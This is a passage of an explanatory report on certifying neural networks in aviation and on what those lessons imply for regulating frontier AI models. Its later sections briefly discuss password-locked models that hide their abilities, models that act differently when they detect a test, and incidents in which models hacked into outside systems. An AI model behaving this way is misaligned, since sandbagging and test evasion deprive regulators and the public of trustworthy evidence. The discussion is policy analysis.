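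Other causes of the delay are plausible, but they are inferences. SAE and EUROCAE both have to approve the text, so each change has to satisfy SAE's voters and the people who commented through EUROCAE. EASA wants a single document for aircraft and air traffic systems, which prevents the committee from finishing the aircraft part first. The FAA objects to the draft's emphasis on process, which is hard to fix with a few edits. Some of the research also came late. The MLEAP project did not report until 2024, and it left the question of generalisation open for deep networks.

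The pace is not unusual for aviation either. In 2024, EUROCAE started a group to revise DO-254, which engineers have used since 2000, and it expects the update to take four years. Seven and a half years is slow for a new standard on an unfamiliar technology, but the main problem seems to be that the forecast of 2021 was too optimistic.

### What likely applicants can judge

Engineers who build these systems are the right people to judge whether a requirement is feasible, what records a development team can realistically keep, and where the new steps should connect to DO-178C. A regulator working alone can easily get these wrong, as EASA did with its objective on generalisation bounds.

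The same engineers are badly placed to decide how much evidence is enough, because every extra test flight costs their employers money while passengers and people on the ground bear part of the risk. Large companies can afford to send staff to meetings for seven years, but start-ups often cannot, so the standard may suit organisations that already have big certification departments. Pilots have little formal say in EUROCAE's leadership. The European Cockpit Association has a cooperation agreement with EUROCAE but no seat on its Council or its technical advisory committee.

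So far the draft does not seem written to make approval easy, since it excludes the critical functions that would be worth the most to manufacturers. The regulators on the committee may be the reason, or perhaps nobody there knew how to assure such functions. The authorities can also refuse to recognise the finished text, or accept it with conditions. Either would be more awkward for EASA than for the FAA, because EASA's staff help to write the standard and EASA has a vote on the Council that approves publication.

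## Which systems have been approved, and which have stalled?

While the standards committee worked through its comments, companies could still seek approval by agreeing on a method with the authority for each product. By December 2026, only one learned system seems to have received full approval this way. It warns the crews of Embraer's E2 airliners when they may run out of runway. Brazil's aviation authority approved it before EASA did.

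| System | What the network does | Assurance level | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embraer's runway-overrun warning | Helps calculate whether the aircraft can stop in time | Not published | Approved in Brazil and the EU |
| Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level | Suggests an altitude | D | Method agreed with the FAA, no product approval reported |
| PilotEye (Avidyne and Daedalean) | Spots other aircraft | C sought | Two of four audits passed by October 2025, no approval reported |
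| Ailumina Vista (Daedalean) | Does the same job on helicopters | C sought | No approval reported |
| Daedalean's landing guidance | Finds the runway for a pilot | C planned | Forecast for 2023, no approval reported |

Simpler networks may have reached aircraft earlier. Avidyne's founder, Dan Schwinn, told Aerospace Testing International in 2023 that neural networks had already been used to analyse engine data, but never in a critical real-time application.

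### A warning about running out of runway

Embraer's Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System (ROAAS) keeps recalculating, during the final approach and after touchdown, whether the aircraft can stop on the remaining runway. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) lists the inputs as speed, weight, flap setting, braking ability and the state of the runway. If the margin is too small, the system alerts the crew, who can break off the landing before touchdown or change how they brake afterwards.

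Small changes in these inputs make a large difference to the stopping distance. An aircraft that touches down at 70 metres per second and slows by 2 metres per second every second needs 70² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1,225 metres to stop. At 75 metres per second, it needs 1,406 metres. On a wet runway where it slows by only 1.5 metres per second every second, it needs 1,633 metres even at the lower speed. A realistic calculation has more inputs, and the aircraft's computer has to repeat it continuously.

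ANAC, Brazil's civil aviation agency, said in December 2025 that Embraer used multi-layer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer of units feeds the next, because they calculate quickly and take up little memory. This suggests that the networks replace a slower calculation, as the ACAS Xu networks replace a table, although ANAC did not describe how Embraer trained them.

Airbus researchers had studied the same idea for braking distance. Slides by Ducoffe (2022) describe training a small network on examples from an existing reference model to reproduce its answers. An estimate that is too short can hide a real danger, while one that is too long only causes a needless alert. Ducoffe therefore treats a network as safe if it never gives a shorter distance than the reference model.

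Suppose engineers prove that a network's answer is always within 40 metres of the reference model's. If they add 40 metres to every answer, the network can no longer underestimate, but it may overestimate by up to 80 metres and cause more needless alerts. The proof covers only the network, not the data entered into it. If someone enters "wet" for an icy runway, and the aircraft slows by only 1 metre per second each second, it will need 2,450 metres to stop instead of 1,633. That difference of about 800 metres is far larger than the network's maximum error of 40 metres.

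Embraer also benefited from a performance standard for runway-overrun warnings that EUROCAE had published in 2017, so it did not have to work out from scratch what such a system should do.

### What Brazil and EASA approved

ANAC wrote a special condition for aircraft systems that use neural networks and machine learning, and announced it on 29 December 2025 in connection with the approval of ROAAS. The networks in ROAAS are frozen, and ANAC classed the system as AI Level 1 because it only warns the pilot and cannot move the controls. ANAC did not publish the system's assurance level.

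*Embraer E2 recebe certificação para alerta de excursão de pista na Europa* (Cardoso, 2026) reported that on 17 July 2026 Embraer announced EASA's approval of a runway-excursion alert for the E2. Manufacturers and EASA had expected the first AI Level 1 approvals in 2025, so the approval came a little over half a year late. *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* (Dubois) had named runway-overrun warnings as the likely first application and traffic detection as the next, but traffic detection has not yet been approved.

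It is unclear whether the European approval covered neural networks. Donald (2026), in *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA*, writes of "predictive algorithms", and neither Cardoso nor Le Journal de l'Aviation mentions neural networks either. Embraer would have had little reason to build a different version for Europe, so EASA very probably approved the networks. If it applied its own guidance, they are at assurance level C or lower. But two months later the agency still described AI assistance for aircrew as "being explored", which would be odd if an example was already in service.

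The approval is good evidence that a regulator can accept a frozen network on an airliner, but much weaker evidence that a regulator will accept a camera system, because Embraer's engineers, like those at Collins, can check the network's outputs against conventional calculations.

### What PilotEye can see

Avidyne makes cockpit displays for small aircraft. Avidyne's Schwinn heard of Daedalean's work in 2016, visited Zurich in 2018 and formed a partnership with Daedalean in 2020. Avidyne announced PilotEye in July 2021 at the AirVenture show in Oshkosh, Wisconsin (Avidyne, 2021). Avidyne was to provide the hardware and its experience of certifying avionics, and Daedalean was to provide the neural networks.

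PilotEye is meant to find aircraft that do not broadcast their position. By 2023, according to Aerospace Testing International, it could detect, track and classify aeroplanes, helicopters and drones. *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article by the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), also lists birds, gliders and parachutes. The results appear on an ordinary traffic display, and the pilot can zoom in on a target with an iPad.

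One camera faces ahead with a 60° field of view, and two face the sides with 80° each, for a total of 220°. The other 140° are behind the aircraft, so PilotEye would not detect a faster aircraft catching up from there.

The system could detect a Cessna 172, a common four-seat aeroplane, at 2 miles (3.2 kilometres). Two such aircraft flying straight at each other at 120 knots each would meet about 26 seconds after detection, which leaves time to look, decide and turn. The system could detect a small drone of up to 9 kilograms only at a few hundred yards. If the aircraft and drone are 300 yards apart and closing at 120 knots, the pilot has about four and a half seconds, which is probably too little to do much.

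Daedalean recorded about 500 hours of video in rented aeroplanes and helicopters. From this video it took 1.2 million images of 7,000 encounters with another aircraft that served as the target, and people marked the aircraft in the images. Each encounter produced an average of about 170 images. Because those images are similar, the number of encounters is a better guide than the number of images to how much the network could learn.

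If Daedalean tested PilotEye on 7,000 fresh encounters and it missed none, the rule for failure-free tests would give 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one aircraft in about 2,300. Whether that is enough depends on how often another aircraft comes dangerously close. If this happens once in 100 flight hours, the limit is one miss in about 230,000 hours, which is better than the one in 100,000 allowed for a major failure. If it happens once in 10 hours, the limit is one in about 23,000, which would not meet that standard. Both figures assume that planned encounters with a target aircraft resemble the ones that surprise a pilot.

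### Five years of forecasts

The application for a supplemental type certificate dates from December 2021. According to Daedalean's *Robust & Safe*, the FAA issued an issue paper and EASA issued a certification review item in April 2022. Regulators and applicants often revise such documents several times before they agree, and Daedalean did not say whether or when the two sides closed these.

The partners wanted approval at assurance level C. CoDANN II rates an unannounced failure as hazardous when another aircraft is on a collision course, though, and that rating would normally call for level B. The partners may have argued that the two rarely coincide, or that the pilot is looking out anyway. In any case, EASA would not have accepted a learned component at level B.

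In 2022, Daedalean expected approval for both traffic detection and landing guidance in 2023, then an upgrade to assurance level B in 2024 so that the landing system could control the aircraft directly in an emergency. In May 2023, Schwinn still gave 2023 as the target for PilotEye but saw "some risk to that" because the system was so new. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that Daedalean expected approval by early 2025. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*, a promotional article from 2025, gave the end of that year as the new date.

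By then the FAA and EASA had sent delegations to Daedalean's offices for several week-long visits and completed two of four "stage of involvement" audits. These audits usually cover planning, development, verification and the final review, in that order. The forecast therefore left about half a year for verification and everything after it, and verification is where the worst problems with a camera network arise.

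In October 2025 AOPA also reported that two audits had been passed, and said the third had been due to start that summer. Neither company appears to have announced any progress since. Certification projects are confidential, so the work may be continuing, but the companies would probably advertise an approval because it would be a world first.

No one has published the reason for the delay. Bas Gouverneur, then Daedalean's chief executive, told AOPA that nobody had begun a practical test of the new concepts before this project, and that the two agencies were watching each other's progress to make sure they agreed from the start. A joint process should spare the company from proving everything twice, but it may also be slower because an objection from either agency can delay both approvals. Embraer instead got approval from its home authority before EASA's, but its system was so much simpler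 that the comparison proves little.

Retraining could also have been a problem. In 2023 Daedalean was sending new versions of its software to test partners several times a year. It could hardly have kept up that pace for a certified product if each version had to be assured again.

### The sale to Destinus

On 5 August 2025, Daedalean and the European drone maker Destinus announced that Destinus would buy Daedalean. Destinus (2026) announced on 5 January that it had completed the purchase, which it valued at 180 million Swiss francs (about $225 million).

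Destinus had once planned a hydrogen-powered hypersonic aircraft. By the time it bought Daedalean, it was "fully focused" on uncrewed aircraft, mainly for defence, a spokesperson told AIN (*Drone Developer Destinus Buys Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Daedalean*). It wanted Daedalean's technology for navigating without GPS, recognising objects and coordinating swarms of drones. Daedalean had more than 150 technical specialists. Gouverneur said the merger built on the companies' existing work together.

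Both companies said civil work would continue. Gouverneur told AOPA that the traffic detector would "probably" be the first safety-critical product in civil aviation to use machine learning, and the company hoped other developers would seek its advice on certification. In its January announcement, Destinus promised that Daedalean's team would keep supporting civil aviation, including pilot assistance, but it did not mention PilotEye or give a date for any approval.

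The appointments fit the military plans better. Gouverneur became Destinus's chief military program officer, and the new projects included interceptors, cruise missiles and attack drones. Civil certification rules do not apply to such weapons, so Destinus can use Daedalean's networks in them without approval from EASA or the FAA. In their statements, the companies did not give difficulty with certification as a reason for the sale, and the price suggests that Destinus valued the technology as it was.

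The announcement also describes Daedalean's technologies as "certified" in a stock paragraph, but names no certificate. AOPA had reported a few months earlier that no safety-critical AI had been certified for civil aviation, and nothing in the announcement contradicts this.

### Air taxis and tablets

Companies that build air taxis have tested learned systems, but few have explained publicly what part these systems play in their applications for approval. In 2022, Daedalean joined Embraer and its air taxi company, Eve, for a week of test flights in Rio de Janeiro, which were meant to show what autonomous flight over a city would involve. Daedalean did not expect a system at AI Level 3 to be ready for certification on air taxis until 2028. Air taxi makers already have to win approval for new propulsion and flight controls, and a neural network would be another new technology to approve. Aerospace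 Testing International gave this as the reason PilotEye would appear on ordinary small aeroplanes first.

Some AI can reach a cockpit without certification. MITRE, a US research organisation, has been developing a "digital copilot" since 2015. It runs on a portable device, monitors the radio and reminds the pilot, for example, to report at a place the controller has named. The company behind ForeFlight, a popular app for pilots, has adopted some of its features. A tablet the pilot carries aboard is not part of the aircraft's design, so it needs no supplemental type certificate. This is reasonable for reminders, but pilots may come to rely on such advice as much as on certified equipment.

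### Landing an aircraft without a neural network

Since 2020, Garmin, an American avionics maker, has had a system called Autoland that can land an aircraft on its own. If the pilot collapses, a passenger presses a button, and Autoland chooses an airport, flies there, lands and brakes to a stop. The FAA first approved it on a small propeller aircraft, and it has since spread to others. *Phenom 300EV Earns Triple Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reported in August that Embraer's light jet was the first aircraft in its category with the system. The FAA approved it for the Epic E1000 AX on 30 September, and owners of aircraft already delivered can have it activated (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX Turboprop*).

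Autoland has far more authority than ROAAS, yet it was approved more than five years earlier because Garmin used conventional software. The system gets its position mainly from satellite navigation and looks up runways in a database, so it does not need to recognise them in images. Its programmers could write down requirements such as "never choose a runway shorter than the aircraft needs" and then follow DO-178C.

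Autoland's safety case is also easier to make because the system is meant for emergencies. It takes over when nobody aboard can fly the aircraft, so even an imperfect landing system would save lives, provided that it does not take control when the pilot is well. PilotEye, by contrast, would be on during every flight, and pilots who trusted it might look out of the window less.

Daedalean also planned an emergency landing system for 2024, but one that used a camera and neural networks. It could have worked where GPS was jammed, which is difficult for Autoland because it relies on satellite navigation. The regulator would have needed evidence of how the network performed on runways that were not in its training data.

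## Which lessons carry over to governing general AI?

The learned systems that have come closest to approval each do one job, such as working out whether an aircraft can stop in time. Since 2020, researchers, campaigners and the head of a leading AI company have proposed borrowing from aviation to govern general AI, meaning models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can write, program and do many other things. Researchers call the most capable ones "frontier models".

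### Who has made the comparison

Will Hunt of the University of California, Berkeley, published an early comparison, *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, in 2020. According to a summary by Gupta (2020), it used aviation as a case study in adopting AI safety standards, starting with non-critical uses. A later version of the summary, in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, adds that aviation companies voluntarily invest in testing and are open about their mistakes. The Boeing 737 MAX is a large exception to that openness.

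*Certified Safe* (2024) contains a much more detailed plan, modelled mainly on the FAA's type certificate. Developers would need permission to train any model above a threshold of computing power, and again to release it.

| Stage | New aircraft | Frontier model under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Before building | The manufacturer discusses its design with the FAA and applies | The developer describes the model, forecasts its abilities and gets permission to train it |
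| Agreeing what to prove | Both sides settle the requirements and the tests | The same, while training is under way |
| Proving it | Ground and flight tests | Experiments that the regulator verifies |
| Approval | Type certificate | A "deployment card" with the conditions for release |
| In service | Mandatory fixes for unsafe aircraft | Continuing safety and security measures, and recall if necessary |

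The plan cites the safety record of US airlines, which had only two deaths between 2010 and the plan's publication. That period of few deaths ended in January 2025 with a fatal collision over Washington. It is also unclear how much certification contributed to the record, since pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control improved too.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's maker Anthropic, called for a regulator modeled on the FAA. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Large companies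 can afford tests that small ones can't, but the tests may still be needed.

### Does the United States already license AI models?

American developers may already need something close to permission. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events from 2026:

- On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.
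- On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which later returned.
- On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request.
- On 8 July, news came that the administration had cleared a broad launch.
- In early August, the administration reportedly finished the framework but did not publish it.

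The think tank concludes that the system is voluntary in name only. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* reached the same conclusion from the order itself. By contrast, an analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the order creates no licensing and that courts would quickly stop any scheme without a basis in statute. A source told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

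Both descriptions can be accurate. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had good reason to agree because it had just seen Anthropic lose access to its market.

The arrangement still differs in an important way from aviation licensing, which rests on public rules. An aircraft maker can read section 25.1309 and argue that its design complies. In October, Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's article, wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear even which models the American framework covers. The FAA rarely publishes its issue papers either, but those papers interpret public rules.

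### Safety cases for frontier models

Whoever decides on a release needs the developer's evidence in some usable form. One proposal is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included it in their safety policies. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, they could look like this:

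- **Objective:** the model gives a novice no meaningful help in making a dangerous pathogen.
- **Argument:** the model fails at tasks easier than the real one, so it could not help with the real one.
- **Evidence:** test results from specialists who tried hard to get the model to succeed.
- **Scope:** this version, with these tools, until the next update.

This argument stops working once a model passes the tests. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards are effective or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Both claims are harder to support, because the developer has to rule out behaviour that the model is capable of.

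*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises this work from the perspective of safety engineering. Safety engineers begin the safety case during development and keep revising it until they retire the system. Most safety cases for AI only justify a release after training has finished. In aerospace, by comparison, the paper says that careful decisions throughout development make a system safe to use, and passing the final tests is only part of the case. The paper also objects to a published example that links evidence directly to the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument for why those results should rule out attacks that nobody tested.

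The criticism fits EASA's emphasis on how a developer manages data and training. It is also persuasive for general AI, because a low score on a pathogen test is easier to believe if the developer removed detailed virology from the training data.

Two competent reviewers may disagree about whether the argument in a safety case is good enough, which is also a weakness of the FAA's three Overarching Properties. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where the document merely confirms a decision the company has already made.

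### Matching the evidence to the danger

Collins Aerospace and the FAA could agree on a method partly because a bad altitude suggestion does little harm. The equipment around the network limits what a mistake can do. A general model might correct an essay in one conversation and help plan a cyberattack in the next, so its developer can't grade its risk by function.

One substitute is size, which aviation also uses. Aeroplanes above 19,000 pounds or with at least 20 seats fall under the stricter rules for transport aircraft (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). For AI, *Certified Safe* suggests a threshold such as the 10²⁶ calculations in a 2023 executive order. But the danger of a 19,000-pound aeroplane changes little from year to year, while developers keep getting more ability out of the same computing power. On one widely used test, a model from late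 2023 with 7 billion weights beat the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. Regulators can use a threshold to decide who has to take the tests, but they have to update it often and can't use it in place of the tests.

Aviation's numerical limits are harder to copy. For each commercial rocket launch, the FAA allows no more than 0.0001 expected casualties from debris, toxic release and blast, which is equivalent to one casualty in 10,000 launches. Engineers can estimate this from the rocket's path and the number of people below. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. As a fallback, *Certified Safe* mentions reducing the risk as far as reasonably practicable once it is below a clearly unacceptable level. That would still let a regulator ask for more evidence where the danger is greater.

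### Certifying a use instead of a model

Daedalean's landing system worked only within stated limits of distance, light and visibility. General models have no such limits because users can type anything, and nobody can fully specify what makes an answer good. The difference is partly one of degree, since nobody can specify every image of a runway either. But engineers can check the landing system's output against the runway's true position, while a legal or medical question may have several defensible answers.

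A common proposal is to certify a particular use of a general model. Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft discharge letters from its patient records, and a doctor will check every letter. The developer can then define the operating conditions, assess what happens if a letter lists the wrong dose, and collect a test set. This is the closest equivalent to what EASA and the FAA do, because they approve a network only as part of equipment with a stated purpose.

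But some dangers don't depend on a model's intended use. Someone who stole the hospital's model could ask it about pathogens. *Certified Safe* proposes that developers get permission before training a model, partly because a thief can copy it as soon as it exists, even if the developer never releases it.

It would therefore make sense for existing regulators to approve uses in which a mistake might injure somebody, and for a separate body to test the most capable models for a short list of catastrophic dangers.

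### Approving a version that will soon be replaced

EASA and the FAA both require a frozen network. A released general model is usually a fixed file of weights too, so the principle carries over, but it is harder to apply because developers replace general models quickly. An early draft of the June executive order would have given the government access for up to 90 days before a release, which *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* called longer than an entire product cycle. Collins worked with the FAA for more than a year on a network that suggests altitudes, and a developer could release four generations of a general model in that time.

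Regulators could keep up with new versions only by reusing evidence from earlier ones, and aviation regulators have not worked out how to do that. Reusing evidence is harder for general models because a new version may have abilities that the old tests did not measure.

Even a frozen model can become more dangerous if the developer connects it to new tools. A model that could only write code can do more harm once it can also run code. Aviation regulators handle a similar problem by requiring a separate approval to install equipment in an aircraft, even if the equipment itself is already approved. An AI regulator could likewise approve the model together with its tools.

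The regulator also has to know that the approved version is the one in use. *Certified Safe* warns that a company could submit one model and release another. In aviation, every new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate showing that it matches the approved design. For AI, an inspector could compare digital fingerprints of the approved and deployed weight files in minutes, but only with access to the computers that serve customers.

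### Users and models that defeat the tests

A runway detector has to cope with natural hazards such as fog, but a general model has to withstand users who deliberately search for its weaknesses. If a safeguard fails in one attempt out of 1,000, an attacker whose software makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). Real attackers also learn from their failures, so they may need fewer attempts. A failure rate measured on ordinary users is therefore nearly useless for estimating this risk. Aviation offers little help here, since EASA warns that no recognised protection against deliberate attacks works in every case.

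A general model might also behave differently during a test. Daedalean's network performed the same calculation whether or not it was being tested, but the text given to a general model may reveal that it is being tested. *Certified Safe* cites research on "password-locked" models, which imitate a less capable model until the user enters a password. People would have built the deception into such a model on purpose. Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected official emissions tests and polluted less during them, are a closer precedent than anything in aviation.

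If an AI system can tell tests from real use, a long run of tests without a failure shows only that failures are rare in tests, which undermines the statistics behind certification. Regulators could keep some tests secret and make them look like ordinary use, but they could not be sure the disguise worked. They would also need evidence from inside the company. According to *Certified Safe*, an employee who defied supervisors first alerted the authorities to Volkswagen's deception. The paper recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers in AI companies.

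### Starting with low stakes, research and standards

Aviation began with low-stakes uses, as Hunt advised. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation* (2025) found that standards bodies had concentrated on uses such as route planning and predictive maintenance. This gave regulators practice at little risk, though they learned little about camera-based systems from working on one that advises on altitude.

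The advice works for particular uses of general AI. A hospital can try a model on appointment reminders before using it to draft letters about medication. The advice works less well for the model itself. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 could reveal ordinary faults, but probably not whether the model can help build weapons, because trusted partners are unlikely to try. Having fewer customers also doesn't remove a dangerous ability.

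Joint research between regulators and developers needs less adaptation. EASA based its guidance on its projects with Daedalean, and MLEAP showed that current methods could not meet one of the objectives in that guidance for deep networks. Britain's AI Security Institute already does similar work and has published sketches of safety cases for frontier models. Parts of both EASA reports with Daedalean stayed confidential, so the lesson is to agree early on what will be public. An AI regulator could require that methods and failures be published, and withhold only details that would help an attacker.

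Relying on industry standards looks riskier, since a law that requires companies to follow a standard has little effect until the standard is written, and SAE and EUROCAE have still not published theirs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, found a similar gap. The proposal gave much more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessing.

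*A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the government set the standards, with advice from industry and independent researchers. This seems a better starting point for general AI, because most of the people at risk have no seat on an industry committee. The government would still need engineers who understand frontier models, many of whom work for the developers. Until there are standards, a regulator could settle requirements project by project, as the FAA does with issue papers. It could then publish those requirements with the trade secrets removed.

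### Learning from incidents

Airlines learn a great deal from nonfatal events. *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (University of North Dakota, 2025) explains that anyone who works in the aviation system can report a problem anonymously and without punishment. Analysts combine the reports with other data to find the precursors of accidents. In testimony to Congress, the FAA described a shared database with more than 30 million digital flight records that airlines had supplied voluntarily.

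Other reports are compulsory. According to Elias, aircraft operators and repair stations must tell the FAA about serious failures and defects. If the agency finds an unsafe pattern, it can issue an airworthiness directive ordering every operator to inspect, repair or replace the part, so one airline's discovery can protect passengers on all the others.

AI lacks aviation's century of accident records, but it has begun to produce near misses. By August 2026, developers had disclosed several incidents in which models hacked into outside systems. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI said voluntary reports had proven insufficient and called for mandatory reporting backed by the power to investigate. Amodei also wants prompt reporting of serious incidents. Aviation's experience suggests combining mandatory and voluntary reporting, so that companies must report serious events and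 employees can report smaller ones without fear of punishment.

Incident reporting would miss some harms, because a person who used a model to plan an attack may never mention it, whereas a plane crash leaves wreckage and a flight recorder. Regulators would also have to act on the worst dangers, such as an engineered pandemic, before the first incident. Still, governments could adopt incident reporting sooner than any other part of the aviation system because it needs no threshold, specification or finished standard.

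### When the manufacturer does the regulator's work

The FAA has long lacked the staff to check every detail of a new airliner itself. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, it lets manufacturers' employees do part of the certification work on its behalf. Congress encouraged this, and in 2018 told the agency to make full use of delegation to reduce delays.

That October, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and another crashed in Ethiopia the following March. The two accidents killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, an automatic system that could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added it because new, larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. A single faulty sensor could trigger it, and Boeing had not told pilots that it existed.

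*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on an 18-month investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency from Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. According to Good Morning America's report on the committee's preliminary findings, Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical, which helped the company avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training. This matters for any regulatory system that bases the amount of evidence it requires on the level of danger.

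An applicant that understates the severity of a failure gets a lighter review, and the later steps may never expose the mistake. An AI developer could get a lighter review in the same way by wrongly reporting that its model is too weak to help with cyberattacks. An independent reviewer therefore needs to check the severity rating before anyone decides how much other evidence to require.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The House staff concluded that the regulatory system was flawed, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in five months. An official committee quoted in FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* defended delegation, warning that radical changes could undermine the collaboration and expertise behind aviation's safety record.

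Bringing all the work back into government would probably not have been enough. The FAA's own technical experts had no conflict of interest, but Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports the finding that their managers sometimes overruled them.

Congress kept delegation and tightened it. According to Elias, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020:

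- required extensive changes to the delegation programme and the FAA's oversight of it;
- made it illegal to put undue pressure on the employees who do delegated work;
- required manufacturers to have formal systems for managing safety risks;
- told the FAA to update its guidance on how pilots interact with cockpit systems;
- repealed two of the 2018 provisions on speeding up certification.

Proposals for governing AI differ on who should evaluate the systems. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects. Private evaluators would not be the developer's employees, unlike the Boeing staff who were delegated certification work. But if developers choose and pay the evaluators, one known for being lenient may get more business.

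A single body would avoid that competition. A writer in Lawfare proposed one in April 2026, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Google adopted the idea in June. However, a Cato Institute analysis (2026) points out that the Constitution limits how much coercive power Congress can give private parties, and a body that could keep a model off the market would have a lot of that power. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the government itself examine each developer.

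Whichever of these a country chooses, the 737 MAX case is a reason to leave the final decision on severity with public officials. Developers could also pay into a common fund, and the government would assign the evaluators and pay them from it.

### The cost of waiting

Although caution in certification can prevent deaths, it can also cause them by delaying safety equipment. PilotEye's developers first hoped for approval in 2023. If the system works as intended, every year of delay leaves pilots without warnings about aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Nobody seems to have estimated how many collisions it would have prevented.

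There is better evidence that certification is slow. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill to speed up approval of air taxis and similar aircraft, a process that has historically taken years. The bill has support from both parties and would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving issue papers. Congress was considering these new instructions to hurry less than six years after it repealed its earlier ones.

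An invented example shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a traffic detector would prevent four collisions a year but has a 10% chance of a hidden fault. The regulator can approve it now or test it for two more years, which would reveal any fault. Approving it now would prevent eight collisions over those two years if the detector is sound, or 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 on average. Waiting is better only if the fault would cause more than 72 collisions before anyone noticed, because 0.1 × 72 = 7.2. That many seems implausible for a device that only advises pilots, so the regulator should probably approve it now.

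Much of the argument over general AI rests on the same calculation. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that mandatory government vetting would do little for security and would harm innovation and competition, which would make even a short delay a waste. Amodei also worries about delay, but mainly for products that AI helps to create. New drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through regulation, and Amodei wants regulators to prepare faster routes for them while being stricter with the AI models.

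That distinction makes sense when the worst outcomes are as different as a pandemic and a faulty discharge letter. If a model has even a small chance of helping someone start a pandemic, a few weeks of testing are a small burden by comparison, provided the tests can detect the danger. A doctor already reads every letter the hospital's tool writes, so a year's review of the tool could easily do patients more harm than good.
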